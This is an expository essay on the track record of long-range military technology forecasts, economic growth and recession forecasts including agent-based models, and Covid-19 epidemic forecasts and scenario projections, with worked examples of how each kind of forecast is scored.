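Some people try to name future technologies decades ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. One forecast was that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts, and another was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

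A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, an experimental system in use, or a system for sale, even if the armed forces had not widely adopted it. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for 2000, which found a similar pattern. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Its author suggested that the trends in computing were already clear in 1967, which would fit the results on cost curves.

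Fye and colleagues (2013) found a much worse record. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of the technology forecasts in that study succeeded at lead times of up to ten years, and only 14% at 11 years or more. Each of these forecasts named a year and counted as a success only if the event came within 30% of the lead time on either side of that year. A forecast made ten years ahead could therefore be up to three years early or late.

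The two results cannot be compared directly because the studies treated timing differently. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020 and gave partial credit, while Fye and colleagues gave no credit for a technology that came at the wrong time. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a robotic scout would be available in 2020, and a company started selling one in 2005. Kott and Perconti's judges would score the forecast as entirely true. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the scout arrived 15 years early and their rule allowed an error of only about seven years for a lead time of 24 years. The difference between 0.76 and 14% may therefore partly reflect that it is easier to foresee a technology than its date, and it does not show that military forecasters were better.

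The 0.76 figure also doesn't measure skill, because Kott and Perconti had no baseline to compare it with. They note that a major weapons programme often takes about two decades from concept to first use, so someone in the 1990s could have done well by listing projects already under way. They also removed forecasts too vague to judge. However, their sources sometimes disagreed. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on the ground or in the air, so at least one had to be wrong.

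The lack of a baseline matters even more in small studies. Kott and Perconti mention one from 1981 that made 18 predictions about mental health care in 2011, nine that something would happen and nine that something would not. Thirteen (72%) were right, but coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 20.

A more serious limitation, according to Kott and Perconti, is that they did not count the technologies that nobody had forecast. An army can suffer as much from failing to imagine a weapon as from preparing for one that never arrives. Researchers could estimate how much the forecasts missed by asking experts to name the most important military technologies of 2020, without showing them the old forecasts, and then checking how many the forecasters of the 1990s had mentioned.

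## Growth and recessions: economic forecasts and agent-based models

People who forecast economic growth have two advantages over people who try to name future weapons. They know in advance what they are predicting, usually the change in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). They also have an obvious baseline, the average growth rate, though it is hard to beat more than a few months ahead.

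### How far ahead forecasts are informative

Suppose that an economy grows by 0.5% in an average quarter, and that half of any departure from the average carries over into the next quarter. If it grows by 1.5% this quarter, the best forecasts for the next three are 1.0%, 0.75% and about 0.6%. The news wears off, and the forecast drifts back to the average. If α is the share that carries over, the skill of the best forecast, measured against the average, is

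skill h quarters ahead = α^(2h).

When α is 0.5, skill is 0.25 one quarter ahead, 0.06 two quarters ahead and less than 0.02 three quarters ahead. A longer record of past growth would not improve the forecasts, because the rest of the variation comes from shocks that have not happened yet.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested how far ahead real forecasts remain informative. They used the average forecasts of professionals surveyed by the firm Consensus Economics for seven large economies and the euro area from 1996 to 2016. One test counted forecasts as informative if their squared errors were clearly smaller than those from always predicting the average outcome. The other required forecasts and outcomes to rise and fall together.

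For quarterly GDP growth, the median limit across the eight economies was one and a half quarters on the first test and two quarters on the second. For inflation it was three quarters on both, partly because the forecasters were predicting the change in prices over a whole year. A forecast for two quarters ahead therefore includes months that are already over. Their longer forecasts for the United States in 2016 settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the period.

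Changes that a government announces in advance are an exception. Japan raised its sales tax in large steps on dates known well beforehand. When Breitung and Knüppel included those periods, forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative at least six quarters ahead.

These limits may be somewhat too short, because the baseline was the average of the same years the forecasters were predicting, which nobody could have known at the time, and because the data covered at most 79 quarters. In one simulation, forecasts contained a little information four quarters ahead, but the tests detected it in only 1–3% of runs. Breitung and Knüppel also cite a study that found forecasts of annual growth informative up to six quarters ahead. Even so, economists often publish forecasts for longer periods than these. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, published by the Bank of Canada, notes that meteorologists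 rarely issue forecasts beyond the point where they become uninformative, while economists have no generally accepted estimate of where that point is.

### Recessions

An average over all quarters may hide the forecasts that matter most. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted every year in which GDP fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 cases, or 12%. The private forecasters' record was as follows:

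| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recessions |
|:--|:--:|:--:|:--:|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right in 1,153 of the 1,306 cases. The professionals did slightly worse than this baseline in the year before, when they were right in 1,150 cases in April and 1,149 in October. By the following April, they were right in 1,210. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was no better at long range. In April of the year before, it forecast 6 of the 153 recessions.

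The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because they gave a single figure for growth and not a probability of recession. Suppose GDP grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 3% in a recession. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of recession should expect growth of 0.6% on average. If a recession occurs, this forecast counts as a miss, although a 40% warning would have been valuable. Expected growth falls below zero only when the probability of recession exceeds 50%.

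But the figures contained little warning of this kind either. In April of the year before a recession, forecasters predicted about 3% growth on average, close to their average for all years. They then cut their forecasts month by month, but too slowly. They also missed booms, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that forecasters lacked information and were not simply afraid of raising a false alarm. That evidence is ambiguous, because forecasters afraid of standing out would also miss booms.

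Forecasters who leave out recessions will be too optimistic on average. In the example above, with recessions in 12% of years, growth averages 2.3%, so someone who always forecasts a normal year is on average 0.7 percentage points too high. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the IMF's short-term growth forecasts had little bias, but its forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. Leaving out recessions may be one reason for this pattern.

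### Forecasts since the pandemic

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) lists the typical errors of the Bank's own forecasts, in percentage points:

| Forecast | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|:--|:--:|:--:|:--:|:--:|
| Inflation, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Inflation, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| GDP growth, 2015–19 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
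| GDP growth, 2022–25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The Bank compared its forecasts with those of a simple model that extrapolates each variable from its own past. Over 2015–25, the simple model's errors for the current quarter were about three times as large as the Bank's. One year ahead, they were 20% larger for inflation and 30% larger for growth. Two and three years ahead, there was no difference. For unemployment, the simple model was more accurate up to a year ahead, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic wage subsidies.

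A central bank can lack skill at forecasting inflation two years ahead partly because its policy succeeds. The Bank is supposed to keep inflation at 2%. If it raises interest rates whenever it foresees higher inflation, and this works, the only rises in inflation that still occur are those it could not foresee. Its forecasts are also conditional on interest rates following the path that financial markets expect.

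UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank estimates that about half of that error came from later rises in energy prices driven by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But inflation then stayed high for longer than the Bank expected, and its forecasts were repeatedly too low. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that a run of growing errors in the same direction was a sign that the trend had changed, and that the Bank reacted too slowly. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) nevertheless found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks, so those benchmarks had missed the surge too.

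Reacting faster to news would not always improve forecasts. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, found that the IMF's forecasts for more than 150 countries overreacted to news, though less so to bad news. Some news also reverses quickly. In April 2025, after a sudden rise in tariffs, the IMF cut its forecast of world growth for that year by half a percentage point to 2.8%. It raised the forecast to 3.0% in July, after governments had lowered some of the tariffs.

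### How an economic agent-based model works

Central banks commonly use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In the standard versions, a few typical households and firms plan ahead rationally, and random shocks push the economy away from its long-run path. An agent-based model instead simulates many individual decision-makers who follow simple rules, and adds up their actions. If a firm sells less than it expected, it may lay off workers, who then spend less at other firms. A slump can therefore grow out of the agents' reactions to one another.

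Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) built a full-size model of Austria in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. It has 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million others and roughly 600,000 firms in 62 industries, as well as a bank and public bodies. They calibrated the model, choosing its numbers to match the real economy, and took most of these numbers directly from official statistics. Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other, which shows how much flour, energy and transport a bakery needs. Government accounts give average tax rates, and household accounts imply that people spend about 94% of their disposable income.

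The model starts from a real quarter, with the right GDP and the right size for every industry. Each simulated quarter then has four steps:

1. The agents forecast growth and inflation with a rule like the one in the example above, in which part of the latest departure from the average carries over. They re-estimate that part as new figures arrive.
2. The computer draws random shocks to these expectations and to things the model does not explain, such as foreign demand for Austrian goods.
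3. Firms, households and the bank act on their rules. Firms look for workers and buyers look for sellers, and some of them fail to find what they want.
4. The computer adds up all sales, wages, taxes and debts. The totals include GDP, and the new balances are the starting point for the next quarter.

Poledna and colleagues repeated this for up to 12 quarters. They ran each forecast 500 times with different random shocks and used the average.

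### What counts as validation

Economists have called models validated on very different grounds. Most often, they have meant that a model reproduces known regularities, called stylised facts, such as booms and busts, a few huge firms among many small ones, or very unequal wealth. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) describes this kind of validation as typical of the field before turning to forecasts for Italy.

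Reproducing regularities is weak evidence that a model can forecast the economy, because so many models can reproduce them. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models describe the economy well enough to forecast it. If all 10 produce booms and busts, but so do 80 of the other 90, then passing this test raises a model's chance of being one of the 10 from 10% to only 11% (10 in 90). The same problem arose with Heaps' law, which is consistent with both an expanding set of possibilities and a fixed catalogue.

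Fitting past data is more demanding, since the model has to match particular numbers in particular years. The review *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) gives an early example, a model Barbara Bergmann published in 1974 that could fit American statistics from 1967 to 1970. But a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit a short record, and Poledna and colleagues quote the criticism that agent-based models have enough to match any pattern.

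The best test of a model is to forecast data that were not used to build it. Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021) describe the field's caution about such forecasts in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*. Organisers had to cancel a competition to predict the 2018 Swedish election, and other modellers later appealed for documented examples of models that had predicted something useful about a social system. Some modellers reply that explanation is worthwhile in itself. A simulation can show how traffic jams form, for example, without predicting a particular jam. But anyone who uses a simulation to choose a policy relies on at least a conditional forecast.

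### The Austrian test

Poledna and colleagues calibrated their agent-based model to 39 successive quarters from 2010 to 2019 and forecast 1 to 12 quarters ahead from each. They mainly compared it with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. The agent-based model tended to have substantially smaller errors for GDP, especially at long lead times, but the differences were not statistically significant, so they could have been due to chance. They also compared the agent-based model with a standard DSGE model and concluded that it could compete with both.

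Matching the standard models was an achievement for a type of model that had rarely been used for forecasting. But the test was easier than real forecasting. It used revised data and input-output tables that Austria publishes with a delay of four or five years, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The test period also began after the financial crisis and ended before the pandemic.

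Establishing a small advantage would take much more data. The 39 quarters contain only three 12-quarter periods that don't overlap. Even if the 39 one-quarter forecasts were independent, a model that was closer to the truth 60% of the time would win about 23 of the comparisons, and a coin toss would do at least as well about one time in six. The Austrian test needed almost ten years of data to make 39 comparisons, whereas a weather centre collects 39 daily forecasts in under six weeks.

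Later papers disagree about why the model did well. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended the approach to 38 countries and reported smaller errors than the original model, which it attributes to more realistic rules, more detailed data and systematic calibration. In its Austrian example for 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but none of the models predicted investment well. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) claims that the agents' rules hardly matter. Its much simpler model of Austria also produced competitive forecasts, with about 183,000 times fewer agent steps. The two models shared little except the input-output tables and the way firms combine inputs, so the paper credits the tables. That conclusion is too strong. The tables may not have mattered much either, since the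 vector autoregression did not use them and was not significantly worse than Poledna's model.

### Britain's lockdown

The best-known success came during the pandemic. On 21 May 2020, Pichler and colleagues published a forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%, so they missed by 0.6 percentage points. The median forecast of banks and other institutions (a 16.6% fall) missed by 5.5 points, and the Bank of England's (a 30% fall) missed by about 8. The forecast by Pichler and colleagues was partly a nowcast, because more than half of the quarter was over when it was published, but the other forecasts also date from May.

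Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, explain how the model works. It is simpler than the Austrian one, with a single firm for each of 55 industries and a single household, and it moves forward one day at a time. The lockdown first reduces the labour available to each industry:

share of labour lost = (1 − share of work people can do at home) × (1 − share of the industry that is essential).

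If people can do 40% of an industry's work at home and half of the industry is essential, the industry loses 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of its labour. Shortages then spread to its customers, and its suppliers receive fewer orders.

How far shortages spread depends on which inputs an industry can do without. In the strictest standard model, output falls in proportion to the scarcest input. Closing restaurants would stop steel production in that model, because steelmakers buy restaurant meals. In other standard models, firms can replace one input with another, so steelmakers could use more energy, or even more meals, in place of iron. Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts whether production in each industry could continue for two months without each of its inputs. They applied the strict rule only to the inputs that the analysts considered critical, such as iron and energy for steel.

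The modellers also checked how lucky they had been by rerunning the model with six versions of the labour losses and five assumptions about inputs. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the average error in total output was within about 10 points in either direction. In the other two, the model predicted a collapse of about 50%. The forecast therefore depended heavily on choices the modellers made by judgement. When they repeated their original choices with better data on stocks and some corrections, the errors for individual industries shrank but the error in the total grew to 2.5 points, so at least part of the original accuracy was luck.

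The total also hid large errors that partly cancelled out. In the original forecast, the average error for an industry was about 14 points. Even in the version that Pichler and colleagues preferred afterwards, car production fell to 63% of its normal level, when it actually fell to just over 20%. Air transport fell to about 50% in the model and 3% in reality. But the model got some less obvious cases right. Scientific and technical services lost about a quarter of their output, although the lockdown barely affected their staff, because other firms ordered less from them. Cement makers recovered when building sites reopened.

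This forecast was made after the pandemic shock had happened, so it only had to predict how the shock would spread. The links between industries are useful for that kind of question, and an average of past growth does not contain that information.

### Use by central banks

Researchers at the Bank of Canada have adapted the Austrian model to Canada as CANVAS, for forecasting and studying monetary policy. Researchers at the Bank of England and Hungary's central bank have used agent-based models of the housing market to study limits on mortgage lending. For its main forecasts, the Bank of England still relies on statistical models for the first two quarters and then on a DSGE model called COMPASS, along with more specialised models and staff judgement.

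Hommes and Poledna have also built an agent-based model of the euro area and applied it to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic. They report that the model enters the 2008 recession without an outside shock. That would be a notable advantage over the forecasters in An and colleagues' study, but Hommes and Poledna designed the model knowing that the recession had happened. Forecasts published before the next recession would be a better test.

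### Will better data and computers be enough?

The physicist and economist Doyne Farmer, who worked on the lockdown forecast and on the cost trends of technologies, is the leading advocate of agent-based models. *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* quotes him and Duncan Foley, who wrote in 2009 that such a model might in principle make useful economic forecasts, but that building one would be, like climate modelling, "a huge undertaking". The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Limits to prediction in economics and elsewhere* summarises a talk in which Farmer named chaos and ignorance as the two limits to prediction, and thought ignorance was the more likely limit in financial markets. If he is right, and the same holds for the wider economy, detailed data on firms and households could greatly improve forecasts, much as satellites and faster computers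 improved weather forecasts.

Sceptics object that these models have too many free parameters. Poledna and colleagues have a reasonable answer: they take most of their parameter values from official statistics and cannot adjust those values to improve a forecast. But they still have to choose the rules by which agents behave, and the lockdown model shows how much such choices can matter. More computing power does not determine which rule is right. Testing the same model on many countries, as the 38-country study does, provides more evidence, but a global recession hits most countries at once, so the results are not 38 independent tests.

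Another objection, from Lucas, is that people may change their behaviour when policy changes. The agents in the Austrian model update their expectations, but the rule they use to do so and the share of income they spend stay fixed. If the government sent every household a cheque, or people began to fear for their jobs, that share might be wrong when the forecast mattered most.

Polhill and colleagues argue that prediction becomes futile beyond the very short term when a system creates new kinds of agents and relationships that the model does not contain. They think this is the most serious difficulty, ahead of complexity and computing power. Even in a complex system, a model may be able to rule out some outcomes, which can be enough to be useful. Their argument is Kauffman's applied to simulations, and it has the same weakness, since a modeller may be able to forecast total output without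 being able to name the next industry.

### Simulations with language models

Some researchers now replace the agents' hand-written rules with a language model, which is given a description of a person and a situation and generates a response that person might give. This could help with the problem of changing behaviour, because such an agent can respond to a policy that nobody has tried, though it may not respond as people would. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed studies of these simulations in 2025 and found that many checked only whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable to an observer. Even the more rigorous studies did not adequately establish that the simulations matched the social processes they were meant to represent. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that language models will make the old validation problems worse, partly because nobody can read an agent's rules.

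Believability is an even weaker test than reproducing known regularities, since language models learn from human writing and are good at sounding human. Forecasting past events is also an unfair test, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may reproduce it from memory. Researchers therefore have to use events from after the model's training. The instructions also act as free parameters, as Mori and Johnson's bar experiments showed. Baumann and Starnini predicted how posts would spread among their agents, but checked the predictions against other runs with the same agents, not against people.

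## Covid-19: epidemic forecasts and scenario projections

Agent-based models have influenced epidemic policy far more than economic policy. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published simulations of Covid-19 that helped move the British government from slowing the virus to suppressing it. Their best-known figure, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, is a projection that nobody can score against actual deaths. Other teams published forecasts each week covering the few weeks ahead, and researchers have since scored millions of these.

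### How the Imperial model worked

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted a model built to plan for pandemic influenza. The model placed simulated people in households, schools and workplaces, using census data for ages and household sizes and other records for class sizes and commuting. Infected people passed on the virus at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, with about a third of infections in each setting.

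The results depended largely on a few numbers. Ferguson and colleagues assumed an R0 of 2.4, meaning that each case would infect 2.4 others on average in a population without immunity, based on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan. They set the average time between one infection and the next at 6.5 days and the share of infected people who would die at 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. They then adjusted the number of infections arriving in early 2020 until the simulated deaths matched those recorded by 14 March.

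Without countermeasures, the simulated epidemic grew until so many people were immune that each case infected fewer than one other person. By the end, 81% of the population had caught the virus, and about 510,000 people had died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A rough calculation comes close to the British figure:

65 million people × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths.

With fatality rates of 0.4% and 1.4%, the same calculation gives about 210,000 and 740,000, but the headline figure came without a range.

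Ferguson and colleagues simulated countermeasures by changing how often people met. Isolation, for example, cut a sick person's contacts outside the home by 75% for a week, and they assumed that 70% of households would comply. A package of isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 halved the number of deaths, but at the peak it still required eight times as many intensive-care beds as Britain could provide. Stronger packages added distancing for everyone. This began when intensive-care units diagnosed more than a set number of cases in a week, and stopped when the number fell to a quarter of that. With a threshold of 60 cases, the model gave these British death tolls over two years:

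| R0 | No measures | Isolation, quarantine and distancing for all | The same, plus school and university closures |
|:--:|:--:|:--:|:--:|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 5,600 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000 | 8,700 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 12,000 |

Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by only about a third if there are no measures, because the virus runs out of people to infect. Under the strongest package of measures, the same change more than doubles deaths. When measures hold each case to about one new infection, a small difference in that number determines whether the epidemic grows or shrinks. Over ten rounds of transmission, or 65 days, 1,000 new infections fall to about 350 if each case infects 0.9 others and rise to about 2,600 if each infects 1.1.

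### Why nobody can score the 510,000

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Britain went into lockdown a week after the report appeared, so this condition was never met. Great Britain recorded more than 150,000 Covid-19 deaths over the next two years, but the gap between the two figures does not measure the model's error. Nor does it measure the lives saved by lockdown, because many people would have avoided crowds without an order and vaccines arrived during those two years. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, found in a simpler model that even a small behavioural response to the epidemic could delay its peak by up to 50%.

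Britain adopted measures similar to the report's stronger packages, and its death toll was higher than any of the totals projected under them, the largest of which was 120,000. But the government did not switch measures on and off at the model's thresholds, and later variants spread more easily than the original virus. A fair test would require rerunning the model with the measures people actually followed.

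The government's choice depended less on the exact totals than on which strategy would keep hospitals working. Ferguson and colleagues found that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed when they varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 and the fatality rate from 0.25% to 1.0%. The ranking of policies is therefore more trustworthy than any single projected death toll, although all the runs used the same assumptions about how people mix.

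### Testing the code

Researchers later tested the code, now known as CovidSim. With the original version, they reproduced the published results exactly, but only on one cloud-computing service, and their attempts on a Linux machine failed. Reproducing the results confirms that the code produced the published numbers, but not that it describes an epidemic well.

They also examined how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results. The code has 940 inputs, many of which are not used in Covid-19 simulations. The researchers varied 60 of them and picked out the 19 that mattered most. They then ran a newer, public version of the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, with different values for those 19. In one scenario, *Report 9* gave 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and the upper end of the range was five or six times that. The inputs varied by about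 20% around their averages and the death toll by about 61%, three times as much. In the other scenario, which had weaker controls, the death toll varied twice as much as the inputs. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation: how soon an infected person becomes infectious, how well distancing works and how quickly isolation starts.

Part of this increase comes from varying many inputs at once. If a model multiplied ten independent numbers, each uncertain by about 20%, the answer would be uncertain by about 67%. More seriously, even these wide ranges did not capture the recorded British deaths well in either scenario. The simulated epidemics started too slowly, so the virus had probably been spreading in Britain for longer than *Report 9* assumed. The researchers also kept R0 and the thresholds fixed within each scenario, so the full uncertainty was larger still.

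### The weekly death forecasts

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect forecasts in a common format. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Unlike the Imperial team, forecasters at the Hub had to predict what would happen, including the effects of any changes in policy or behaviour. In practice, most models assumed a particular course for both.

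Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models that predicted weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Each forecast consisted of a central figure and a set of ranges. The score for one range is

score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome missed it,

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that between 40 and 60 people will die. If 30 people die, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. A wider range would have reduced the penalty for missing but increased the first term. Cramer and colleagues combined the scores for 11 ranges and the central figure into a weighted average.

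The baseline predicted that deaths would stay at the previous week's level, with a range based on past weekly changes. Eighteen of the 28 models beat it. The best was the Hub's ensemble, whose error was 39% below the baseline's. It combined models from different teams, unlike a typical weather ensemble. From July 2020 it used the median forecast at each probability level. If five models predict 80, 100, 110, 130 and 600 deaths, the median is 110, but the one high forecast raises the average to 204.

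The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. Every model was the best for some weeks and places, but nobody could reliably tell in advance which one it would be. The ensemble's ranges were also the most trustworthy. Its 95% ranges included 90% of outcomes and its 50% ranges included 53%, whereas some models' 95% ranges included only about a third of outcomes.

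Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead, but they beat the baseline by a wider margin. The lowest average error of any model was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four weeks. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so recent case counts help predict them. Economic forecasts, by contrast, lose their advantage as lead time grows.

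Combining models cannot remove errors that the models share. Most models predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges included fewer than 80% of outcomes.

### Cases and turning points

Case forecasters had no comparable early signal, and their forecasts were much less accurate. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. At state level, only 7 of 22 teams' models beat the no-change baseline. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. Near the peaks, models often predicted further growth.

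The baseline always predicted no change, but it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling quickly because its prediction ranges were wider. The other teams' main fault was therefore overconfidence. One entrant, which combined three machine-learning models, did better than the Hub's ensemble, but it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the eventual number of cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% range for most places at every lead time.

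*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the case models did worse than an assumption of no change, and a third did worse than a simple linear trend. It found no advantage for ensembles, perhaps partly because it measured percentage errors, which don't reflect the forecasts' stated ranges. Some errors also came from government decisions that could not be predicted from case counts. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) found that forecasts became less accurate when governments kept changing the rules.

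### Scoring scenarios that never quite came true

Beyond a few weeks, a new variant, vaccine or policy could change the course of the epidemic. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, therefore asked teams what would happen under stated assumptions. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible new variant. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 3 to 12 months.

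No scenario matched reality exactly. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separated errors in the assumptions from errors in the models as follows:

1. They checked whether the true value lay between the two assumed ones, for instance whether vaccine uptake ended up between 70% and 80%. It did for 14 of the 19 questions on which they had suitable data.
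2. They excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant had come to account for at least half of infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
3. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios whose assumptions had come closest to the truth, and scored those projections like ordinary forecasts.

The last step selects scenarios by how realistic their assumptions proved, not by how accurate their projections were. It still makes the projections look better than they were, because nobody could have known beforehand which scenario to use. The scenarios with the most realistic assumptions gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were accurate for the wrong reasons.

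On this test, the combined projections had 46% less error than a no-change baseline for cases, 39% less for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths. Their 95% ranges included about 79% of outcomes, while a typical team's included about 40%.

Unexpected variants overturned the assumptions of 7 of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Each round took about five weeks to prepare, and Omicron made one obsolete before publication. Later rounds included a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues treated these rounds as valid throughout, but they had no data to check how well the real variants matched the assumed ones. A scenario with "some new variant" is also harder to overturn because it is less specific, like a forecast that reserves some probability for something new.

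The projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though the assumed range for Delta's transmissibility was about right. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better. By then, the teams had early data from South Africa, and behaviour was relatively stable.

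### Did epidemic forecasting fail?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2022) attributed the failure to poor data, wrong assumptions, results too sensitive to small changes, a lack of transparency and groupthink, among other causes. They first published the argument online in June 2020, before the large evaluations existed. Some of the same researchers co-wrote *A case study in model failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues), which examined four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York.

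The writer and statistician Nassim Taleb objected instead that many groups had published single numbers for the pandemic, a complaint quoted in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a blog post on both arguments. Epidemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few extreme ones cause a large share of all deaths, so an average of past epidemics is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis regarded forecasts as necessary but unreliable and too pessimistic, while Taleb thought it wrong in principle to base decisions on single figures.

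The main reply is that critics must judge forecasts and conditional projections differently. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* asks health departments to keep the two apart, and Howerton and colleagues' method shows how to do so when checking results. The figure of 510,000 deaths cannot count as a failed pessimistic forecast, because *Report 9* described the condition it depended on as unlikely. But the lockdown doesn't prove the figure right, and the report's defenders must also defend its assumptions. Otherwise, modellers could excuse any error by pointing out that the scenario had not come true.

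Ioannidis and colleagues were largely right to criticize case forecasts, overconfident ranges and the sensitivity of results. Their general verdict of failure does not fit the later death forecasts, which beat a simple baseline, and the ensemble's ranges for deaths were nearly calibrated. Taleb's criticism applies more to the single headline figures in *Report 9* than to the Hub's forecasts, which gave ranges, but those ranges were least reliable during some of the waves when officials most needed them.

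### Two weeks, three months and a year

Officials could use the combined death forecast to estimate the likely range of deaths two weeks ahead, with extra caution once a wave had begun. Most models' ranges were about as reliable at four weeks as at one. Case forecasts were too unreliable to use alone, and Lopez and colleagues recommend reading them together with hospital data and estimates of current transmission.

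Scenario projections could give officials useful estimates three months ahead if the assumptions held, but they were not a reliable guide to the direction of the epidemic. They were right about whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses, and were right for only 24% of the increases. A hospital could therefore use them to prepare for surges of different sizes, but not to choose which week to cancel operations.

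Projections were more useful for comparing policies. Suppose a model projects 150 hospital admissions without a booster campaign and 120 with one, when the true figures would be 100 and 80. Both projections are 50% too high, but the projected reduction of one fifth is correct. Errors do not always cancel in this way, and nobody can observe both outcomes. US officials nevertheless drew on such comparisons when they recommended updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

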